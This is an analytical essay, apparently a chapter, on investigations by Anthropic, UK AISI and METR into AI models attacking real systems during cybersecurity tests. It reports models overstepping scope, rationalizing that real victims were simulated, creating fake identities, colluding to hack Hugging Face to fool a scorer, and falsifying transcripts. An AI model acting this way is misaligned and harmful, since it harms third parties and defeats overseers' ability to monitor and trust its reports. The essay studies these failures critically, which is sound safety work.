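Anthropic began checking its old tests on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs the test.) It argued that the models had been misled by a statement that they had no internet access, and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulations.

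This combines two claims that need different evidence. Engineers can establish that a network was open by inspecting its configuration. The claim about what the models believed came from their reasoning traces, in which they kept calling the internet a simulation.

The July report also contained facts that fit its conclusion badly. Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public registry, had written early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic remarked that a human participant going to the same lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise. In another incident, Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that its target was real, and attacked anyway. A belief in a simulation can't explain that, and Anthropic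 said instead that the model thought the real company was part of the challenge.

On the same day, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the simpler explanation, reporting as fact that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package believing it was part of a simulation.

### The September revision

Anthropic moved away from this explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, where it said it no longer thought the incidents reflected "operational issues alone". It named two failures in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But it hedged the claim about motivated reasoning with "may have", and listed as unanswered whether the models had worked out that the internet was real and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs.

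Anthropic published its full revision on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic now thought the reasoning of Mythos 5 and the internal research model had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated.

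| Question | July answer | September answer |
|---|---|---|
| How did the models reach real systems? | A misconfiguration | A misconfiguration |
| Why did Mythos 5 carry on? | It believed the systems were simulated | It explained away strong evidence that they were real, and was reckless |
| Why did Opus 4.7 attack a company it knew was real? | It assumed the company was part of the exercise | It made that assumption and almost never questioned it |
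| What does it mean that the internal research model stopped? | Perhaps that more advanced models behave better | Perhaps only that it was lucky |

Anthropic still thinks that none of this would have happened if its partner's environment had been sealed as intended. It withdrew only its use of a stated belief to explain, and partly excuse, what the models did. If Mythos 5 reached that belief by discounting the evidence against it, the belief itself needs explaining.

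The first explanation still appeared in press coverage after Anthropic withdrew it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported on the September assessment and said that the environment had accidentally given the model false information and that "the model believed it". The article later described biased reasoning accurately, but with no apparent recognition that this put the belief in doubt.

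### What Mythos 5 could recognize

Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run. It reached the internet at about action 30, settled on its plan by about action 70 and published the package at about action 1,400. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could tell that what it saw in between was real.

Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the run one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original trace, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the incoming evidence as real in only three cases, which Anthropic gives as 1 per cent of actions. (Three would be closer to 0.2 per cent of the whole run, so the percentage presumably refers to a smaller set.) Mythos 5 attributed the output to the simulation 72 per cent of the time and did not address the question in the remaining 27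 per cent.

So the model had the ability to read the signs. The comparison of 79 against 1 is less damning than it looks, though, because the fresh copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. They also hadn't been told that there was no internet access. The original model had, which gave it good reason to expect a simulation and to read ambiguous output differently.

That defence weakens as evidence accumulates. Suppose the prompt made Mythos 5 99 per cent sure that everything was simulated, or odds of 99 to 1. If each output is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one, seven independent outputs multiply the odds of a real system by 2⁷ = 128, which makes a real system more likely than a simulated one. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven outputs. They were not independent, since a sufficiently complete copy of the internet would account for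 all of them at once, and designers of such tests do build in realistic detail. But a copy with working email providers, payment pages and security scanners is a lot to assume for one exercise. Mythos 5 never systematically tested that assumption, and when real scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

### Changing the evidence

A biased reading of the evidence helps explain the attack only if a better reading would have changed what the model did. Anthropic tested this by resampling from action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. At each point, Anthropic edited the transcript to make the surroundings look either more real or more fake, then let the model continue for five turns.

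At action 67, Mythos 5 wrote in its trace that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of reruns without the added signs of reality and about 88 per cent with them. Its actions hardly changed. It acted outside its sandbox, the sealed area meant for the exercise, in about 45 per cent of reruns whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, the rate stayed between roughly 74 and 89 per cent. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at the real thing or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

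The most important result in the assessment is that weakening the stated belief did not make the attack significantly rarer. In July, Anthropic had given that belief as the reason for the attack. If it had been the reason, weakening it should have made the attack rarer.

Some doubt remains, because "might be real" covers a wide range of confidence. A model whose confidence that the situation is real rises from 1 to 10 per cent would start to mention the possibility, but might still sincerely expect a simulation. It would then be taking a one-in-ten chance of attacking strangers, which is bad, but is a different fault from not caring whether they exist.

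In another edit, Anthropic removed the ambiguity by adding a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model therefore did change its behaviour when the transcript stated plainly that the host was real, but Anthropic finds it concerning that nothing less was enough.

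### Asking about harm

Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model's answers are a kind of self-explanation, given in the middle of the act, before it had seen the outcome.

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. The rate was still around 60 per cent at action 170, fell to about 15 per cent by action 250, and was close to zero when the package went out. Evidence that the internet was real grew throughout, so a model that simply weighed the evidence should have become more willing to admit possible harm.

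Compaction occurred at about action 870 and again at about 1,690. Acknowledgements dropped to near zero after the first summary and jumped to about 40 per cent after the second, so the model's apparently hardening belief may depend partly on what the summaries kept. An investigator would have found a model with no doubts at action 1,600 and a much less certain one a hundred actions later.

Admissions of possible harm also rose from 13 to 27 per cent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. They were slightly less common just after a dangerous action (13 per cent) than after other actions (17 per cent). Anthropic calls both effects small and interprets the first as a sign that Mythos 5 suppresses its concerns when talking to people.

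That reading is possible, but the word "private" may also prompt the model to confess. Szeider's models reported less strain after using a tool described as providing relief, although nothing else had changed. If wording alone changes the answer, then one of the two rates doesn't reflect whatever view the model had, and the experiment can't show which. Mythos 5 also denied or failed to mention possible harm in nearly three quarters of its private answers, which is a high rate if it was holding back only in front of an audience.

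Mythos 5's answers under pressure are harder to defend. Anthropic asked it why it was carrying on in cases where it had admitted some chance of harm. In 56 per cent of these cases, it retracted the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. In 7 per cent, it stopped or scaled down what it was doing. One exchange took place at action 81, where the original trace includes a remark that a website's defences against bots smell like the real internet. When asked for the probability that its target was real, Mythos 5 said 5 per cent. When reminded that it had promised not to proceed against a real target, it called the 5 "a lazy hedge" and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent.

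The evidence did not change between the two answers. The model's estimate conflicted with its plan, and it changed the estimate. This is about as clear a case of rationalization as a transcript can provide, whatever was happening inside the model.

### Faint signals inside the model

Anthropic then used the two tools described in the previous section, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the template lens, to look for doubts Mythos 5 had not written down. It found 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of them (19 per cent), the NLA description contained a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no such language.

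The template lens gave a weaker result in the same direction. Activations resembling those that precede words such as "perhaps" and "probably" appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive, since NLAs can confabulate and single-word scores are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports a comparison rate for the template lens but none for the NLA, so a reader can't tell how often "real" would appear in NLA descriptions while a model worked in a simulated environment. The word is also ambiguous. In one description, a real payment page had loaded, which might mean a page outside the exercise or just a proper page rather than an error message.

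The other 190 passages showed no such signal. An NLA can miss things, so the model may still have had doubts there, but the result gives little support to the idea that Mythos 5 knew the truth throughout and wrote the opposite.

Anthropic also ran the NLA on 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, and found stable signs of rationalization in 103 (4 per cent). But the NLA's descriptions of rationalization may only summarize the argument the model was writing at the time (see the previous section).

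### The research model that stopped

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, looked much better in July. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for the target, the model found the public internet and spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether it was real. The model decided it was inside a complete replica and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognized the company's name.

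The tests showed care, but the conclusion was also biased. A separate copy of the model judged 66 per cent of the evidence from this period to be real, while in the original trace the model had labelled 31 per cent as real, 38 per cent as simulated and most of the rest as ambiguous. Some of the evidence did point to a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model repeated the mistake in 75 per cent of reruns, concluding that the internet was a simulation.

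The model's decision to stop may have been due to chance. Anthropic's most hopeful observation in the July report was that this single decision was consistent with newer models responding better, though it warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. But the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns described in the previous section. Other models did no better from the same point, except Mythos 5.1, a newer version, which stopped in about 14 per cent.

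When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model stopped in every rerun. It never stopped when the statement was that the situation was simulated, and with a neutral opening it stopped in 14 per cent of reruns. The reasoning trace was therefore part of the cause of this model's behaviour, but the reruns don't show why the model so seldom wrote that the situation was real, which would have stopped it.

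Having no clear way to end the task probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Anthropic reran the model with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In reruns from the point where the target had shut down, the model always quit within four turns. In reruns from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40 per cent of the time.

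When questioned, this model conceded its bias far more readily than Mythos 5 did. It conceded at least part of the charge in every answer, conceded it fully in 60 per cent, and in 28 per cent went on to conclude that the environment was real. But the model was told that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and was then asked whether that was biased, so the question already contained the diagnosis. The concession is probably correct, since the comparison of 66 with 31 per cent supports it independently, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge, for the same reason as the confessions that Lemkin and Crane obtained.

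Agreement also depends partly on which model is answering. When asked about the same step in the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted bias nearly every time, while Mythos 5 itself did so in about 23 per cent of answers. The newer models had not taken the step, so they may have had less reason to defend it. If Anthropic had shown Opus 5 the July transcript and asked it to explain "its" behaviour, Opus 5 would have readily confessed to something it had not done.

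### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 mostly justified its attack by claiming it was authorized, not by denying that the target was real. It had failed to find the hidden information in about 1,800 actions against its intended target, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. When asked during the attack whether this was a real operating company, it said yes in 89 per cent of answers. When asked whether it was authorized to access the system, it said yes in 75 per cent. Its most common explanation was that the organizers had an arrangement with the company.

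The reruns are consistent with that explanation. When Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years, the rate of action against the company fell only from about 69 to 67 per cent. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining actions were read-only. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

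Opus 4.7's stated belief passes the test that Mythos 5's failed. Opus 4.7 said it was acting because it had permission, and evidence against permission changed its behaviour, so its explanation may well have been faithful in this respect. It was still a poor justification, because the model had no grounds for it beyond the name and its ability to reach the site, and it raised the question of permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. When Anthropic then asked who exactly had authorized it and whether that covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission.

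The fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. This model never called its environment simulated, though in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as connected to the exercise. It also tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. Anthropic has studied this case less closely. A mistaken belief in a simulation appears in only two of the four incidents, so it cannot be the general explanation.

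### Four readings of Mythos 5

The reading closest to Anthropic's July explanation is that Mythos 5 sincerely believed the internet was a simulation and interpreted the evidence in a way that protected that belief. The unambiguous line supports this reading, since a model that didn't care whether the internet was real would have ignored it. So does Anthropic's failure to find evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The result at action 67 counts against it, because the belief weakened visibly without affecting the action, which suggests that the action did not depend much on the belief.

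Indifference fits that result better. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 saw signs that its setting was real and noted that its next step would work either way. But all five concerned practical matters, and none came while it was considering a harmful act. Pure indifference also can't explain why the model stopped when a tool returned an explicit message that the host was real. A threshold would account for both results. The model would go ahead as long as it could still call the target simulated, even if it was quite uncertain.

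Momentum, the tendency to continue because one has already started, has good experimental support. Anthropic reran one incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45 per cent after two turns and 40 per cent after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

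A model may also just give more weight to whatever it has read most recently. Separating the two explanations would require putting three turns of neutral text between the reminder and the action, which Anthropic doesn't report doing. Momentum also can't explain how the attack began, because Mythos 5 had done nothing harmful by action 58, and the added evidence failed to deter it there too. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise in which each model started from scratch. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5, and in each of those runs Mythos 5 treated some part of the situation as fake. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates, because the environment was in fact simulated and an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

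Concealment would mean that Mythos 5 knew the systems were real and deliberately wrote otherwise. The evidence for this is the private-note result and the NLA signals. Anthropic had also reported, in the system card released with the model, that measurements of its internals indicated it was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. But that finding came from other tests, and a model can know that an act breaks the rules without knowing that it has real victims. The evidence against concealment is that Mythos 5 wrote its suspicions in the trace more than once and never tried to hide what it was doing. It also noted that the real version of its plan was not okay, which a model trying to deceive its readers would be unlikely to write.

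A reasoning trace is less reliable evidence if training has taught the model to make it look better. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally rewarded or penalized reasoning traces in some training runs, but did not name the models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an outside critique from Redwood Research, argues that such an error in training Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 significantly reduces confidence that their traces reflect any intention to misbehave. If Mythos 5 inherited effects of such an error, the absence of an admission in its trace would mean less.

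On balance, a mixture of the first three readings explains the results better than any one of them. Mythos 5 seems to have been strongly inclined to finish its task, accepted almost any argument that allowed it to, and become harder to interrupt as it went along. There may be no definite answer to whether it "believed" the argument. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

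Anthropic tested a monitor, built from another Claude model, that checks transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when the transcripts included Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results. The reasoning led the monitor to treat the actions as if nothing real was at stake, which is the conclusion Anthropic had drawn from it in July.

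### Looking for the cause in training

Describing the reasoning as biased does not explain where the bias came from. Anthropic searched its reinforcement learning records and found no single root cause.

Anthropic did find related behaviour. A classifier flagged milder biased reasoning in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0 per cent towards the end. The most common form, at 42 per cent of flagged episodes, was arguing that the tests would not check something. Only 0.5 per cent involved arguing that "this isn't real". A separate search looked for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused by calling its surroundings simulated. It found them in about one episode in 4,000, concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. For some of these tasks, the intended solution was unavailable. The model was right that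 the websites and applications in them were simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may lean towards assuming that they are in one. This is plausible, but the behaviour became rarer during training, so training does not seem to have consistently rewarded it.

Anthropic's decision to remove some early training tasks looks like a contributing cause. A model could not complete these tasks and earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and another without them, and released the second, which its employees found much more usable. It now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from the middle with a wider set of such tasks. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

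This is much better evidence than OpenAI offered for its account of GPT-4o, because Anthropic trained the alternative. But Anthropic used more tasks than the discarded version had contained, so the experiment shows that such training helps but doesn't show how much difference the original decision made. The decision also looks worse now than it did then, because the tests available at the time showed only a small decline, within the normal variation between training runs.

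Biased reasoning, as Anthropic measures it, can't be the whole reason Mythos 5 behaved so badly. Mythos 5 averaged about 4 for biased reasoning, better than most earlier Claude models. Opus 4.6 was among the worst on that scale, yet it took severely harmful actions in only 21 per cent of runs of the simulated exercise, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't resolve this discrepancy, but something else, perhaps Mythos 5's persistence or its greater ability to carry out a plan, must have made its excuses more dangerous.

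### The developer as investigator

Anthropic was investigating its own product throughout, and the July explanation was convenient for it. Operational failures are easier to fix than a model's dispositions, and Anthropic used this distinction to set its incidents apart from OpenAI's, which it had just described. The convenience doesn't prove bad faith, since the company also accepted responsibility for the fixes and criticized the conduct of Mythos 5. A week's work on an alarming discovery, with traces that all seemed to support the same explanation, is enough to explain the error.

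The September account is less flattering, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing results that contradicted its earlier statement. But the account also suits the company in some ways. Anthropic has since replaced the model that did worst, the successors score better, and the company concludes that current training methods can probably deal with these particular failures. Anthropic also chose where to resample, wrote the questions and designed the classifiers that judged the answers. Its researchers read flagged outputs but could not check all of them by hand.

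A later account can also be less accurate than an earlier one on some details. A day after publishing the September assessment, Anthropic corrected two statements in it. The malicious package had been online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the internal research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several. The July report had been closer to the truth on both points.

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can compare what the model wrote with the information it had. The transcripts of the other incidents remain private to protect the organizations the models attacked. Checking the NLA results requires access to the model's activations, which only Anthropic can provide.

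## What outside investigators could and could not establish

Anthropic was studying its own models, but two other organizations have since investigated similar incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined an attack by Mythos 5 on a real person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Neither was a complete outsider, because AISI had run the test in which the attack happened, and METR worked at OpenAI's offices with data that OpenAI supplied.

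### AISI's account of its own test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise and found 10 in which a model had acted against real people or organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The code never entered the project, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

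UK AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and in August it acknowledged that its design choices had, to some degree, enabled the behaviour. It was more careful in describing the model's beliefs than Anthropic had been five days earlier. UK AISI wrote that the evidence was mixed so far and that it could not yet be certain when the model understood that it was acting in the real world, so it had nothing to withdraw later.

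Anthropic's July explanation relied on a prompt in which the models were wrongly told they had no internet access. The system prompt that AISI published for the other test contains no such statement, yet Mythos 5 still described the people it was attacking as simulated, so it evidently could reach that conclusion without a false statement about the internet.

### What Mythos 5 did and what it said when asked

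In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. The original run had used compaction, so at certain points the model's information about its own past came from a single summary. The AISI researchers could edit that summary to control what the model seemed to have learned.

The researchers started from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. The original summary referred to real people with words such as "persona", which they replaced with neutral wording in all their experiments. They then wrote 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence, such as the fact that an account was much older than the exercise. Others stated outright that the maintainer was not an authorized target, or that the attack would affect real people.

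The researchers ran the model 25 times with no clarifications, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16. Each run lasted up to 50 turns, and another AI system without internet access simulated the responses of the model's tools. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summaries and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. The clarifications had already stated that the maintainer was out of scope, so the new section mainly added a command. In Anthropic's reruns too, explicit limits had restrained the models far better than evidence had.

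AISI's result answers an objection to Anthropic's version of this experiment, in which Mythos 5 wrote only that its target might be real. In AISI's version, the model wrote explicitly that an attack would harm a real person.

But the model was not in the middle of an attack when it gave this answer. Asking a model about harm prompts it to consider harm, which it may never do while working on a task. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The experiment shows that Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion from its summary and that its actions did not match that conclusion, but not that it had reached the conclusion while it attacked.

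Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They did not have enough information about its training to check this.

The edited summaries gave good reasons to abandon the attack but still listed it among the next steps, so some of Mythos 5's persistence may have come from following that plan. That would be a form of the momentum Anthropic found. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, a broader measure than Anthropic's count of uploads.

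Mythos 5 was the most extreme case but not the only one. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but was slight or absent in the others.

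### Reasons that don't support the conclusion

A model can reach a false conclusion honestly if the evidence misleads it. To find out whether that had happened, Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and examined the reasons they gave. They compiled 15 kinds of justification they judged clearly invalid, then had the model Opus 5 check whether each answer contained any of them.

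A fact is evidence of a simulation only if it is more likely in a simulation than in reality. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the maintainer's project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, and took it as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted the project as a target. The researchers objected that many human programmers use such assistants. In 34 per cent of answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be the intended one, which assumes what it was supposed to prove. In 21 per cent, it noted that the project matched the exercise's theme, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 12 per cent, it cited the year 2026 as a sign of simulation, as it had in Anthropic's incident.

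Every invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used more of these justifications than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, most likely in order to finish the task.

This one-sidedness is less striking than it sounds. The researchers knew the maintainer was real, so they were more likely to find arguments for that conclusion sound. A model that answers "simulated" will also give reasons for that answer, good or bad. And some of the rejected reasons, though not the circular ones, may carry a little weight. Designers who wanted a model to attack through an AI assistant would almost certainly plant such a file, whereas many real projects don't have one.

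A further experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers took the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, and gave more invalid reasons. Yet Opus 5, reading only the tool calls and their results, judged that the new evidence pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in 6 and pointed towards a link in 1.

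The motive may still not be the whole explanation. In another test, the researchers told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models mostly said the maintainer was real. Because the task was now to find the truth, wanting to complete it gave Mythos 5 no obvious reason to prefer either answer. A general tendency to see simulations, which Anthropic thinks training may produce, would explain the result better. But the result is weak evidence either way, because the test environment really was simulated.

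AISI also found that summaries of a model's reasoning can mislead investigators who cannot read the reasoning itself. In its replications, 15 to 45 per cent of transcripts with summarized reasoning contained a refusal to continue, depending on the model. The original incident transcript also contained one. Järviniemi and colleagues think the refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. An investigator who saw only the summary might have concluded that Mythos 5 had refused to continue and then attacked anyway.

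### Anthropic's analysis of the same incident

On 23 October, the day AISI published its investigation, Anthropic released its own, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It reports that Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of its 43 runs, and covers all nine transcripts. As Bot Mutiny reports, Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". In July, Anthropic had partly excused its models' actions because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. That excuse is hard to reconcile with the word "dishonesty", which would hardly apply to fooling a character in an exercise.

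XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. AISI's diagnosis of motivated reasoning also matches Anthropic's September diagnosis of its own incidents.

Agreement between UK AISI and Anthropic is weaker evidence than agreement between two investigators who had no contact. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two groups worked closely together, shared findings and studied the same transcripts. AISI also relied on an Anthropic model to classify what the models wrote. But the two groups had different interests to protect. Anthropic could have emphasized AISI's decision to leave internet access open, and AISI could have blamed only the model, but each published findings that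 reflected badly on itself.

### Why newer models did better

According to XenoSpectrum, the two organizations disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they noticed they were being tested.

The disagreement concerns results like those from a larger AISI test, in which eight models attempted simulated cybersecurity challenges. The researchers used an automated pipeline to generate 100 scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. They then recorded how often a model tried to send malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the reason stated in its trace.

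| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
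| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column affects how some of the low rates should be interpreted. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might try if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8 usually ran out of space for its transcript before the test ended, so its true rate could be higher.

The rate fell from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to almost nothing in its successors, but AISI says that it cannot confidently credit this to better alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend), because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it does not. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models raised this possibility far more often. In the replications of the original incident, such suspicions generally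 led models not to attack.

AISI holds that the two explanations can't yet be separated, and does not claim that awareness of testing accounts for everything. The case for training comes from Anthropic, which had argued in September that current methods could probably fix the failures in its own incidents. It had some support from an experiment in which training with more impossible tasks reduced biased reasoning, but that experiment did not measure how often a model attacked strangers.

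Comparing only the runs in which a model never mentions a test would not show which explanation is right, because a suspicion can affect the outcome without appearing in the trace. A better experiment would weaken the signs of suspicion in a model's activations and check whether the attacks returned. Outside investigators would need the developer's help to do this with models like these. Both explanations may also be true, if training taught the models restraint and they exercise it most reliably when they think somebody is checking.

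GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent result may overstate how often it would attack real people, because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. AISI still advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. Mythos 5 had wrongly called real people simulated, so a model's statement that nothing is real is a poor reason to disregard what it does next.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

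The Hugging Face incident was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

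The original plan was for two days. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some of these overlapped with the first set. The new material corrected some misunderstandings. For example, the researchers had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent. A report published after the first visit would have included this mistake even though the records behind it were genuine.

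### What the agents wanted

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, which the test's creators say is true of roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer.

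The agents attacked another company to get past such a scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not using one, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The evidence for this motive is better than any in the PocketOS or Replit cases because it comes from messages and traces that the agents wrote while planning and carrying out the attack, rather than from answers to an angry customer. Hundreds of agents left such records, and their work assignments fit the stated aim. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating research sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test, and seemed to stop pursuing it when they found none.

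METR could not test the explanation that the scorer was the reason for the attack. Activity fell after the agents failed to find anything useful about the scorer, which fits that explanation, but a large share of the agents also stopped running at about that time, for reasons METR does not know. A rerun in which the agents learned early that nobody would read their transcripts could show whether the attack depended on whether they expected anyone to read them.

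The motive also doesn't explain why so many agents joined in. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours took part. In their traces, they acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The reasons they gave for joining were that the research would be useful and that they wanted to help other agents. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their willingness, but determining whether it did was outside METR's remit.

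### Records that agents had falsified

Some agents tampered with the transcripts because they feared a scorer would read them. METR found that at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, about 7 per cent, contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering.

All the false entries that METR found were small trials and easy to recognize. In every case it saw, the stated purpose of the tampering was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The agents did not seem inclined to alter their reasoning traces, which is partly why METR could learn what they were doing.

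The seven per cent figure is probably an underestimate. METR used AI models to search for false entries, and the search missed at least one agent known to have made them. Skilful forgeries would also be harder to find. METR thinks a large and successful deception is unlikely, because in that case it would expect to have seen attempts of intermediate skill too, but it can't rule one out.

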